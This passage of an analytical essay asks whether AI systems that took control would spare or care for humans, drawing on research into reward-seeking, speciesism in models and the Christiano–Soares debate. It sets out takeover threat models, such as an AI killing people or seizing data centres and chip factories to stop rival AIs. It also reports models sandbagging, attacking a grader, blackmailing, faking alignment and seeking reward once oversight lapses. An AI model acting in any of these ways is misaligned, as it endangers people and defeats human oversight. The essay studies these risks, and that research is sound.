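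This is a good reason not to expect filial feeling to appear by itself, but it leaves open whether developers could train it into a system on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares think that would go wrong. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to care about many related things, such as sex and good food, and care little about how many descendants they have. An AI system trained to love its parents might likewise end up caring about something related. It might keep people alive against their will. Or it might stop them from having children, make the last generation fairly comfortable and take the rest of the universe for itself.

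The comparison with evolution is imperfect because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and change their methods before the handover. But they would have to notice the mistake, and a system that would keep people alive against their will might look devoted until someone wanted to die. Developers also cannot yet make models reliably do what they intend, according to the Security Institute's letter.

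Gratitude may also extend only to the person who earned it. In the 1240s as-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought enslaved young men and had them trained as elite soldiers, known as mamluks. They owed him their careers and served him loyally until he died, but in 1250 they murdered his son and heir, Turanshah, and soon ruled Egypt themselves. An AI system that felt grateful to its developers might feel nothing for the other eight billion people. If AI systems had designed it, it might not feel much for human engineers either, since they would have built only its distant predecessors.

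### The makers as a threat

Turanshah had been giving the soldiers' posts to his own men. His power to replace the soldiers made him a target because they could kill him.

While humans are in charge, the ability to build a replacement is useful to them, because a developer that distrusts a model can retire it and train another. Soares argues that the same ability would endanger humans once a superintelligence had escaped their control, because they might build a second one that could challenge it, even though they couldn't do so themselves. He thinks a system that didn't care about people at all would find it easier to kill them than to watch them all closely enough to prevent this, particularly since clever people would be trying to evade it. Humans have no such reason to kill animals, which can't build a rival to them, and people clear forests because they want the land.

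A superintelligence might not have to watch everyone, though, because training advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. If five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, a system that took control of their data centres and of the chip factories would remove most of the danger that humans would build a rival. People are already considering similar restraints on one another. Lifland hopes for a slowdown agreed with China, which would work only if each side could check that the other was complying. If humans can manage that, a far more capable system should find it easier. Preventing a rival would become harder if training methods improved so much that a small group could build one on ordinary computers, since the system would then have to search homes as well as data centres.

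There is a precedent for removing equipment and leaving the people alone. In November 1945, American occupation forces destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, to stop the country from developing nuclear weapons. American physicists protested that the machines were for research and useless for making bombs, and the War Department admitted its mistake. A cautious AI system might similarly confiscate computers that people needed for medicine or weather forecasting. Taking equipment rather than harming people might save lives but make human disempowerment permanent, because the system would have a lasting reason to prevent humans from regaining their influence.

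Humans might try to bargain with the AI system by promising not to build a rival if it left them their land. As Katja Grace noted, even an unskilled creature can be worth trading with to get it out of the way. But the system would need a way to check that people kept their promise, and if it could check, it could probably also stop them by force and keep the land.

The threat from a rival system could fade as the first system pulled ahead. Suppose the first system's abilities double every year, and after ten years some people secretly start a rival at the level where the first one began. If the rival also doubles every year, it stays 1,024 times weaker and poses little threat to the first system. But if abilities stop growing after twelve doublings, the first system reaches the limit in year 12 and the rival catches up in year 22. The rival might also do serious damage well before then. So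 a growing gap reduces the danger to humans only if the first system can keep improving or can keep rivals short of chips and power.

A growing gap would make it easier for a system to spare people, but also easier to kill them. A system with no regard for people would do whichever was easier. A system with even slight regard might spare them even if that took slightly more effort or resources, although Soares and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree about how likely that slight regard is.

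Soares's argument also assumes that a single system or united group is in control. In the gradual scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, many AI systems would share power, and any of them could probably design a new competitor faster than humans could, so killing the humans would do little to protect one system from the others. The danger is more serious if a single system has only just taken control, because the engineers who built it would know how to build another and might still have the computers to do it.

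## Does learning from human writing make AI systems care about people?

A superintelligence would have learned most of what it knew from human writing long before it could worry about rivals. Humans had no similar way to learn about animals, and farmers might treat pigs better today if they had grown up reading what pigs thought of their lives. If AI systems pick up some concern for people from human writing, nobody would have had to design that concern, and it might last after humans hand over power.

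Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. This model can continue a sermon or a ransom note. In *post-training*, developers shape how the model normally behaves. They may show it good answers, or reward it when people prefer one of its answers to another. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and a *grader*, usually a program or another model, scores the attempts. Training then makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

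### Why human writing might help

The Cosmos Institute's essay *Alignment By Default?* makes the hopeful argument that people should expect AI systems to be at least partly aligned with human values by default. Today's models are unlike the machine often pictured in older worries about AI, which pursued one goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and ignored everything else. A model can't predict human conversation well without learning that a promise commits the speaker, or that making an excuse means admitting there was a rule to break. By the time post-training starts, the model already has an idea of what helping someone looks like, so developers only have to make helpful answers the usual ones.

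The essay cites a March 2026 comparison of how well models predict people's decisions in strategic games. When players met repeatedly and could return favours or retaliate, models with only pretraining predicted better than post-trained models by a ratio of nearly ten to one. In one-off games, the post-trained models did better. So models seem to learn a good deal from pretraining about how people treat one another, including how they retaliate.

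Human writing also gives AI systems far more information about people than humans have when they speak for hens or for people in 2150. A model trained on many accounts of moving into a care home could predict that a widower would rather keep his dog than have a bigger room. This knowledge is uneven because some people write almost nothing, but people can correct it by speaking up.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

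Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people want, whether or not it wants the same things. A model could therefore understand people without caring about them, as a con artist may understand a lonely widow better than her own children do. The Cosmos Institute's essay considers a version of this objection, in which an actor plays saints and villains equally well without being a saint. It replies that a model that has absorbed the whole range of human moral life has what post-training needs to work. This is a good reason to think that developers can get a considerate model out of pretraining, but it doesn't show that later training will favour the considerate parts of what the model has learned.

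The essay accepts that models inherit people's bad habits too. In tests, Anthropic's Mythos model apparently underperformed on purpose to look less suspicious, and attacked a grader that had rejected its work. The essay compares this to desperate professionals cutting corners. Anthropic also found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and seem to come largely from pretraining. When researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test. AI systems with humanlike faults may be easier for people to understand. But a humanlike mind doesn't guarantee kindness, since the settlers who seized Cherokee land were human.

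Training on writing about human motives may not even produce humanlike motives. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 student volunteers in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, players chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Nobody told them which potions to try, and they earned nothing extra for learning more recipes. The students gradually explored and learned, each in their own way. Most models either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as the students would, helped only a little. The game can't measure kindness, but it suggests that models can be trained on text that presumably includes a great deal about curiosity without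 becoming curious in the way people are.

### What human writing teaches about weaker beings

Human writing also records how people treat beings less capable than themselves, and much of it presents killing animals for food as normal. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models had learned speciesism, which is discrimination against a being because of its species. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,003 casual remarks for the study, such as praise for a pigskin jacket or for goose liver, and three people checked them. The researchers then asked 17 models from six developers whether each remark was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong.

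On average, the models called 86% of the remarks speciesist but only 34% wrong. Their judgements roughly followed Western custom. They condemned 49% of the remarks about fur and 28% of those about meat. More capable models were not consistently stricter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet condemned 30% of the remarks, for example, and Claude Sonnet 4 condemned 21%.

The models could recognise when a remark discounted an animal's interests, but they usually accepted it anyway. A low score isn't necessarily a moral failure, since many thoughtful people see nothing wrong with wearing leather. But if the models learned this behaviour from people, they learned that it can be acceptable to recognise a weaker being's interests and then disregard them.

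In another experiment, four models continued sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, they went along with the sentence 59% of the time on average, although one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, usually objected. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, the models refused 95% of the time. They rationalised violence in 19% of their answers about farmed animals and in fewer than 1% of their answers about the other animals. The minds of pigs and dogs don't obviously differ enough to justify such a large gap, so the models probably learned it from human habits. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that both the training text and post-training aimed at human preferences contributed.

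These habits might protect humans, because people almost always write as though humans matter more than other animals. A model that learned only this ranking would keep putting people first. But it might instead learn a reason for the ranking, such as the idea that beings with better minds matter more, which would be much worse for humans living alongside more capable AI systems.

### What a rule about ability would mean for humans

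Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models moral tests that psychologists had designed for people. On a questionnaire, the models expressed less speciesism than Americans did, scoring from 1.8 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with an average of about 3.6 for Americans. But when asked which of two sinking boats to save, the models nearly always chose a boat with one human over a boat with dogs or pigs, even if it held 100 animals. Human adults favoured humans less strongly than the models did, and children aged five to nine favoured them even less.

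The models' answers changed when the researchers specified how capable each mind was. In these dilemmas, a human and a chimpanzee were dying of the same disease, and there was only enough medicine for one. Both could suffer equally, but their mental abilities varied. The last column of the table applies the models' apparent rule to a human and an AI system.

| Who needs the medicine | Whom people favoured | Whom the models favoured | Whom the same rule would favour if the chimpanzee were an AI system |
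|---|---|---|---|
| A human and an equally able chimpanzee | The human | Neither | Neither |
| A human and a less able chimpanzee | The human | The human, in six of seven models | The human |
| A human and a more able chimpanzee | The human | The chimpanzee, in five of seven models; the other two favoured neither | The AI system |

Under this rule, humans have priority only while they are more capable. The boat dilemmas suggest that this priority could be very strong. If the models saved one human over 100 pigs because they assumed that humans have better minds, a system that applied the same reasoning to itself might put one AI system ahead of 100 people. In a power shortage, it might keep a data centre running and cut off power to a hospital. Some humans would be at risk even without competing AI systems. When the dilemma involved two humans, nearly all the models clearly favoured the one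 with greater mental ability, while people did so only weakly.

The rule might not apply as well to AI. An AI system may not be able to suffer, in which case the human would have far more to lose. A system with a backup can also restart when the power returns, whereas a patient on a ventilator can't. And we can't infer much about ordinary life from a rule for emergencies. A doctor who would give the last dose of a medicine to a mother of three rather than a childless man doesn't neglect childless men the rest of the time.

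Jotautaitė and colleagues call their interpretation provisional. The dilemmas emphasised mental ability, and the models might have given a morally irrelevant trait just as much weight if the dilemmas had emphasised that instead. Models may have favoured humans in the boats because humans live longer or have dependants. The tests were designed for people and were probably in the models' training data, and recent models may detect a test and adjust their answers to appear less prejudiced. The remarks covered only Western attitudes to a limited range of animals. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best systems, and none of the dilemmas involved an AI.

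Even so, the chimpanzee dilemmas can help show whether a model has learned "humans come first" or "the most capable come first", which ordinary conversations would miss. The two rules give the same answer almost everywhere in human writing, because humans have been the most capable beings around. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a similar confusion in a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. People might discover which rule an AI system had learned only after it had become more capable than they were.

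Jotautaitė and colleagues think developers could reduce speciesism in models by training them to judge speciesist remarks differently, since models already recognise such remarks. This might help humans as well as animals. A system that had learned not to discount the interests of beings with weaker minds would have a reason to protect people after it surpassed them in intelligence, though it would probably also object to much of what people do to pigs.

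### A preference for AI-written text

AI systems could also put humans at a disadvantage without weighing anyone's interests. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two consumer products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the one described by a model. Laurito and colleagues, who include Jan Kulveit, first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that future AI systems might discriminate against humans as a class.

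Similar discrimination can occur in hiring, where many applicants use AI to improve their résumés and many employers use it to sort them. A model tends to favour résumés it wrote over those written by people, but also over those written by other models. This suggests that the model favours a familiar style rather than AI systems in general.

Preferring a style of writing doesn't imply hostility to people who write differently. The models that Laurito and colleagues tested were choosing between descriptions, so a human seller could have benefited from the same preference by asking a model to write the advertisement. The tests included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may have different preferences.

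The effects could still be serious if AI systems made most decisions. Suppose AI shopping agents chose products with human-written descriptions 45% of the time instead of 50%. The people selling them would lose a tenth of their sales, and some would go out of business. Humans might get better results by having AI systems write their advertisements, job applications and complaints to the government, but they would then depend on AI systems to explain what they wanted. A model that polished a complaint might also make it less angry than the person intended.

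### Whether concern for people survives reinforcement learning

Even if pretraining leaves a model with some concern for people, reinforcement learning may change that concern. Developers want the model to keep its values while getting better at its tasks, but a grader may score only its performance on the tasks. The model might then learn to care about the grader's approval instead. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking*.

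Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because an honest model and one that seeks a high score behave alike whenever honesty scores well. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task by any means and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping that promise and completing a programming task.

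The researchers did this with early and late versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from a training run without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so its belief about the grader changed the rate by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version. The late version could be very honest, but mostly when it expected honesty to earn a reward.

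The same pattern appeared in harmless choices of coding style. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders. Its behaviour changed much less when users' and leaders' preferences conflicted, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

These were unfinished versions of o3, and most of the tests involved writing code. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't seem to always make models seek reward. Whether it does may depend on how much of this training a model gets and on which tasks.

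Where reward-seeking does occur, it is especially dangerous after the handover. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may stop behaving as intended when oversight "no longer has leverage". Such a model could treat people well for years because they, or graders they controlled, rewarded it for doing so. People might mistake this for regard and discover their mistake only after they had lost their leverage.

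### How training can wear kindness away

A model can also lose a good habit even when training doesn't penalize that habit. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread. In its simplest form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average level over one generation equal to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, the score of an attempt takes the place of reproductive success.

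Suppose a model considers the interests of the people its work affects in half of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time because being considerate takes effort, while the others succeed 70% of the time. If training reinforces successes in proportion to their number, and the grader doesn't check whether the model was considerate, considerate attempts make up about 46% of the reinforced attempts (0.30 out of 0.65). After ten rounds at the same success rates, the model is considerate in about 18% of its attempts. In an experiment with a very simple simulated model, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* similarly found that traits correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became less common.

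Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides another way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This is useful because arguments about how reinforcement learning changes a model's values have mostly been qualitative. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit that helps with spreadsheets may be useless in chemistry, but trying to please the grader can work in both. Concern for people is useful across tasks in the same way only if most graders reward it.

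Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" training, in which the outcome can depend on the dispositions a model had before reinforcement learning began. This somewhat supports the hopeful argument, because a model that is usually considerate after pretraining may get most of its early rewards while being considerate. But *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* warns that the character a model gets from early post-training may not be stable under reinforcement learning. A grader can see what a model did much more easily than why it did it, so the same score can reinforce good or bad motives.

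Developers can also reward good behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), using realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The training improved results on several other tests of alignment, according to *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026). Samyani and Jozdien got similar results with one open model. It behaved better even in subjects the training hadn't covered, and it was harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried, perhaps because their training data wasn't good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

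Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained models on insecure code, and the models began to assert that humans should be enslaved. Anthropic later found that models that learned to cheat on its programming tasks also sabotaged work and pretended to be aligned. It could prevent this in several ways, including by stopping the cheating or adding varied safety training. Reinforcement learning can evidently strengthen or weaken a model's concern for people, depending on what the graders reward.

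### When AI systems teach and grade one another

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and use models as graders. If this replaced training on human writing, that writing would affect new models only through earlier ones. A model can pass on its preferences through text that seems unrelated to them, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. Concern for people might survive this way, but the copying isn't exact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used teacher models that preferred different shades of red. A student model that learned from the vermilion teacher shifted more towards red and scarlet than towards vermilion.

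Something close to caring about people could be much worse than actually caring about them. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, imagine a system that keeps people alive against their will. Preferences can also spread from one model to another through scores alone. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes hidden traits passing from a judge model to the model whose answers it scores. Humans could read every answer and every score without noticing that the scored model's values had shifted.

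The choice of grader can also determine which systems survive. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a "lineage", such as all the copies of one assistant. In each generation, every copy faces the same situation and must either send a document, which completes its task, or withhold it. Only the copies that take the rewarded action continue, so the lineage dies out if they all choose wrongly. Suppose people reward sending the document in 70% of generations and withholding it in the other 30%, when withholding is better. If a fraction *f* of the copies send it, the lineage's long-run growth depends on 0.7 log *f* + 0.3 log(1 − *f*), which is highest when *f* is 0.7. In the fastest-growing lineage, therefore, 30% of the copies withhold the document.

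If an automated grader checks only whether the assistant completed the task, it rewards sending the document every time, and versions of the assistant that always send it spread fastest. Developers could replace such a grader before handing control to AI. After that, if businesses run by AI kept whichever systems finished the most work, a system that paused to check whether its work would harm people would be at a disadvantage, however much human writing its predecessors were trained on.

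## Does existing now protect people?

If training weakens an AI system's concern for people, those alive at the time can complain, and before the handover they can make developers fix it. People who will be born in 2150 can't complain now about what happens this year. Living people therefore have an advantage over future generations, but existing now only helps those who can object and get developers to act, which pigs can't do.

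### What living people can do

Living people can go to court, and future generations depend on them to do so. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional because it left too many of the emissions cuts until after 2030. Some of the complainants were young, and the court accepted that drastic cuts later could restrict their own freedom. It also held that people not yet born have no individual rights to enforce, although the state has a general duty to protect the environment for them. The Philippine Supreme Court had gone further in 1993, when it let a group of children sue over logging on behalf of later generations as well as themselves.

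Living people also have names and faces, which may make others more willing to help them. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave more than twice as much to charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. A 2023 replication did not find this effect, so it may be weak or unreliable. Nobody knows whether AI systems would show the effect. All eight billion living people might be equally identifiable to a system with a file on each of them.

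Living people can accept or refuse an offer as well, though an AI system might talk them into accepting. Their most useful advantage is probably time to prepare. In England, a woman with early dementia can sign a lasting power of attorney, which lets her daughter manage her money when she no longer can. She can cancel it while she still understands what she is doing. After that, she depends on her daughter's honesty and on a court that can remove her daughter from the role for dishonesty. People today are in a similar position to the woman when she signs. They can choose who or what will act for them and put their wishes in writing, but once AI systems are in control, only AI systems could remove a dishonest representative.

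### Harm without a victim

Living people can also make a complaint that future people may not be able to make. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), calling it the *non-identity problem*.

Suppose a country can either conserve its groundwater or use it up. Using it up makes the country richer for a century, after which the farms dry out and people are much poorer, though their lives are still worth living. The choice affects which jobs exist and where people live, and so who meets whom and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would come from a different egg and sperm, and would be a different person. Parfit asked how many people could truthfully claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or cars. If the country uses up its groundwater, probably no one living there two centuries later would have been born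 if it had conserved the water.

Ana, a hypothetical person born on one of the dry farms in 2230, can't say that the policy made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed. The same is true of everyone else born that late, so the policy made life in the country worse without making any of them worse off.

Parfit rightly thought that such a policy could still be wrong. One explanation is that the outcome is worse if badly off people live than if different, better-off people live instead. But on that explanation, the country has not wronged Ana in particular.

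A farmer who is forty when the wells run dry does have a personal grievance, because she would have existed under either policy and been better off under the other one. Everyone alive at the handover could make the same comparison. If AI systems took land from a man born in 1990, they could not justify it by saying that he owed them his existence.

They could offer that excuse to people born later. AI systems that ran the economy would influence where people lived, whom they met and when they could afford children. The systems might influence births more directly through dating services and fertility clinics. A woman born in 2150 on a crowded reserve might never have existed without the policy that put her grandparents there. If clinics had selected embryos likely to grow into placid adults, she might not want to complain.

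Most people would still think something had gone badly wrong, as they do about Kavka's couple, who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. But an AI system might count something as harm only if it makes somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been. Such a system could choose worse and worse conditions for people not yet conceived without harming any of them by its own standard.

### Offices that speak for future people

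Future people can't complain, so a few countries have appointed someone to represent them. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, led by a former judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from government bodies and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which could delay the bill. When his term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post.

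Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He investigated complaints from the public, mainly about the environment, and could call on polluters to stop. In 2012, a new constitution merged his office into that of a general ombudsman. One of that ombudsman's deputies still speaks for future generations, but has less independent power than Fülöp had.

Wales has had a future generations commissioner since 2016. The commissioner's strongest power, under section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, is to review whether a public body is taking proper account of the long-term effects of what it does. The body has to cooperate and reply to any recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them. Commissioners had used this power only twice by March 2026, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Equality and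 Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, announced a review of energy policy that July, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026).

Walker told the committee that he has the weakest type of commissioner role in Wales. The children's commissioner, for example, can usually point to a declaration of rights, and the Welsh language commissioner can enforce legal standards. Welsh ministers also control Walker's budget, and a change in accounting rules has stopped him from saving money for expensive reviews.

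The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) reports the committee's conclusion that progress has been slow and uneven and that public bodies still choose short-term fixes. One committee member, Mick Antoniw, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", according to the Caerphilly Observer. Environmental groups told the committee that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision.

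The law has defenders too. Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe, said that merely threatening a review had sometimes got results. Some health officials feared that stricter enforcement would make public bodies less cooperative. The committee wants the commissioner to be able to start legal challenges, and wants parliament, instead of ministers, to appoint the commissioner and fund the post.

Walker can enforce little of what he asks for. His latest request, in November 2026, was for Wales to stop approving AI data centres until it had national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). He can argue publicly for this pause but has no power to impose it.

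The researchers Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop told the committee that Israel's commission closed because it had too much power. If they are right, an office for future people has to choose between annoying the government and achieving very little. Three offices are too few to prove this, and Hungary merged other specialist ombudsmen at the same time. But in all three countries the office depended on politicians it was supposed to restrain, and the people it spoke for could not vote to defend it.

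### A proxy that people can dismiss

The foreword to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) is written as a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old in 2050 who thanks today's public for making difficult decisions. A real child in 2050 might wish the public had made different decisions, but the Commissioner cannot ask her. Living people can tell a proxy that it has misunderstood them and, if they have the power, replace it when it doesn't listen.

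The threat of dismissal seems to make officials more attentive. Voters elect electricity regulators in some American states, while politicians appoint them in others. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found in 2003 that households paid less for electricity in states with elections. But low prices may leave companies with less money to maintain the grid, in which case today's customers benefit at the expense of later ones.

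An AI proxy would be harder to supervise than an electricity regulator. People would have to judge whether it was serving them well, and it might be very good at persuading them that it was. It might also learn to tell people what they wanted to hear, since they would be deciding whether to keep it.

A bigger difficulty is that after the handover, humans could dismiss only proxies that had no power. Like the Welsh commissioner, such a proxy could advise and object but not compel. It could still tell the powerful systems what people wanted, which would help if those systems cared. People would gain more from dismissible AI proxies before the handover, when the proxies could help them keep control.

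### How little kindness might be enough

Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued in 2023 about how much the powerful systems would have to care. Their disagreement concerned *weak agents*, beings that have preferences but no power to enforce them. Christiano's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Humans care a little about what weak agents want, simply because those agents exist. Collectively they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on it.
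2. Humans are the only example so far of minds this capable, so it would be strange to feel sure that AI systems will care a million times less.
3. If AI systems spent even a trillionth of their resources on what living humans wanted, those humans might live well.

The last step depends on how much AI systems would own. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nearly twenty times as much power as humanity uses now. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would take more than that, a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output. But for a civilization that had spread to a thousand similar stars, the Earth's sunlight would be less than a trillionth of its energy.

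Christiano doesn't think this makes a takeover safe. He puts the chance that one would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thinks it would be a grave and irreversible mistake even if everybody survived. He claims only that people shouldn't treat extinction as certain. Training might make AI systems somewhat kind, since they learn from kind people and developers reward them for being, or at least seeming, kind. A very small amount of kindness would also use so few of a system's resources that there would be almost no pressure in training to remove it.

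Soares accepts that a trillionth could be enough if a system cared in exactly the right way. But he thinks few of the many ways to satisfy a person's preferences are good for that person. A system might grant every wish, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. A system trying to give a baby what the baby wants would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop and learn the meaning of friendship, which they never asked for. He suspects that AI systems would likewise want to improve humans in their own ways, and that these improvements would usually leave nobody recognisably human alive.

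Christiano's best reply is that ordinary helpers consult the people they are helping. If somebody hates the help, a kind person tries something else, without needing a complete theory of what the other person would want after long reflection. He thinks one might start with about a 50% chance that AI systems would care in this sense, and that arguments could lower that to 10%, but hardly to 0.1%.

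Soares's best answer is that people might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. For example, teenagers who could permanently commit to their opinions could ruin their lives without anyone overruling them. But Christiano's argument moved him slightly towards thinking that an AI system might keep people alive and change them instead of killing them.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about survival. A system that asked people what they wanted, and stopped when they objected, would avoid most of the disasters that Soares describes. But the system would have to treat a refusal as a reason to stop, which even the well-meaning travellers in Zagorac's spaceship example did not do. Being able to refuse also would not protect people from a series of changes if they welcomed each one.

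Another reply in the same discussion was that a mind might decide, after enough thought, that existing beings deserve no special treatment. This is awkward because similar reasoning explains why draining the groundwater was wrong. If what matters is how good lives are and not whose lives they are, a system could justify replacing today's people with happier ones. Designers who wanted to protect future people from the non-identity problem would have to do so without removing the protection living people get from already existing.

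### The same argument in 2025 and 2026

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, restates the pessimistic side. It points out that even people who love nature might want to remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI system that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to edit them first, because its preferences would affect one another. Or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that every animal counts as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts.

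In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and require well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would want, at least slightly, to keep humans alive, and about a 70% chance that they would want this enough to stop the expansion from killing most people.

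Greenblatt still expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AI systems take over, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. One reason is that the systems might kill people to seize or keep power, and a slight wish to spare them wouldn't prevent that. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, instead expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back rather than wait for the expansion to kill them.

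A gradual loss of power might avoid this violence, since the AI systems would have less need to fight anyone. But Greenblatt also warns that slight kindness may achieve nothing if many AI systems are racing one another and can't agree to slow down together. Kulveit and colleagues' gradual scenario centers on that kind of competition. A firm run by AI might be willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans but not a tenth of its market share.

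A slight preference may also lead an AI to devote no resources to satisfying it. Someone who likes peaches a hundred times as much as apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. A billionth of everything an AI civilization could reach might be an entire galaxy, which the civilization might have other uses for. But human kindness doesn't usually work like this. Few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, even if they could think of plenty to do with it. Whether AI systems would be equally reluctant probably depends on whether they treat killing itself as something to avoid or only compare the final results.

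*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humans will survive and perhaps live very well, because providing for them would take so few resources that even slight concern for their welfare could be enough. It also predicts that they will be permanently disempowered. If it is right, kindness could prevent absolute disempowerment but still leave people relatively disempowered forever.

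### Animals exist now too

Christiano's claim about what people spend on weak agents is plausible. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is a little over $100 million, and Americans alone give billions of dollars a year to charities for animals and the environment. Yet billions of animals live on factory farms. Christiano accepts that people kill cows when it helps them get something else they want, which in this case is meat. So a small amount of kindness protects weak beings mainly when the strong have little to gain by hurting them.

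If AI systems have no use for human bodies, humans would be better off than cows. But humans will still occupy land and use energy. The hopeful argument holds only if AI systems become so rich that leaving humans their land is a trivial sacrifice, and if they stay kind during the earlier period when that sacrifice is not trivial.

Farmed animals also show that being an identifiable victim may give little protection. A caged hen is a particular bird that would be better off outside the cage, so the non-identity problem doesn't excuse the farmer, but farmers still keep hens in cages.

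People have long excused how they breed animals, however, by saying that the animals would not otherwise exist. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen said that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, because there would be hardly any pigs without it. Breeders have produced chickens that grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Almost nobody who saw a lame chicken struggle to reach its water would be satisfied by this excuse, even though its breeders have not made it worse off than it would otherwise have been. That chicken could not have been a healthy bird of a slower-growing breed.

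Unlike the wild ancestors of chickens, which couldn't foresee farms or set any conditions in advance, people can foresee the handover and try to prevent it or to choose what kind of systems will hold power afterwards. Existing now helps them only if they use that opportunity before the handover.

### People born after the handover

A permanent loss of control would mostly affect people who don't exist yet. Suppose the population stays at eight billion and 100 million people are born each year. After 80 years, nearly everyone alive would have been born under AI rule. After a thousand years, 108 billion people would have lived under it, and only about 7% of them would have been alive when it began.

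Once born, these later generations could describe their lives and object to them, which future people cannot do now, and an AI system that cared could listen. But they would have had no part in choosing the system, no chance to correct it before the handover and no memory of humans being in charge. And whenever they complained about a policy that predated them, the system could answer that they would not have been born without it.

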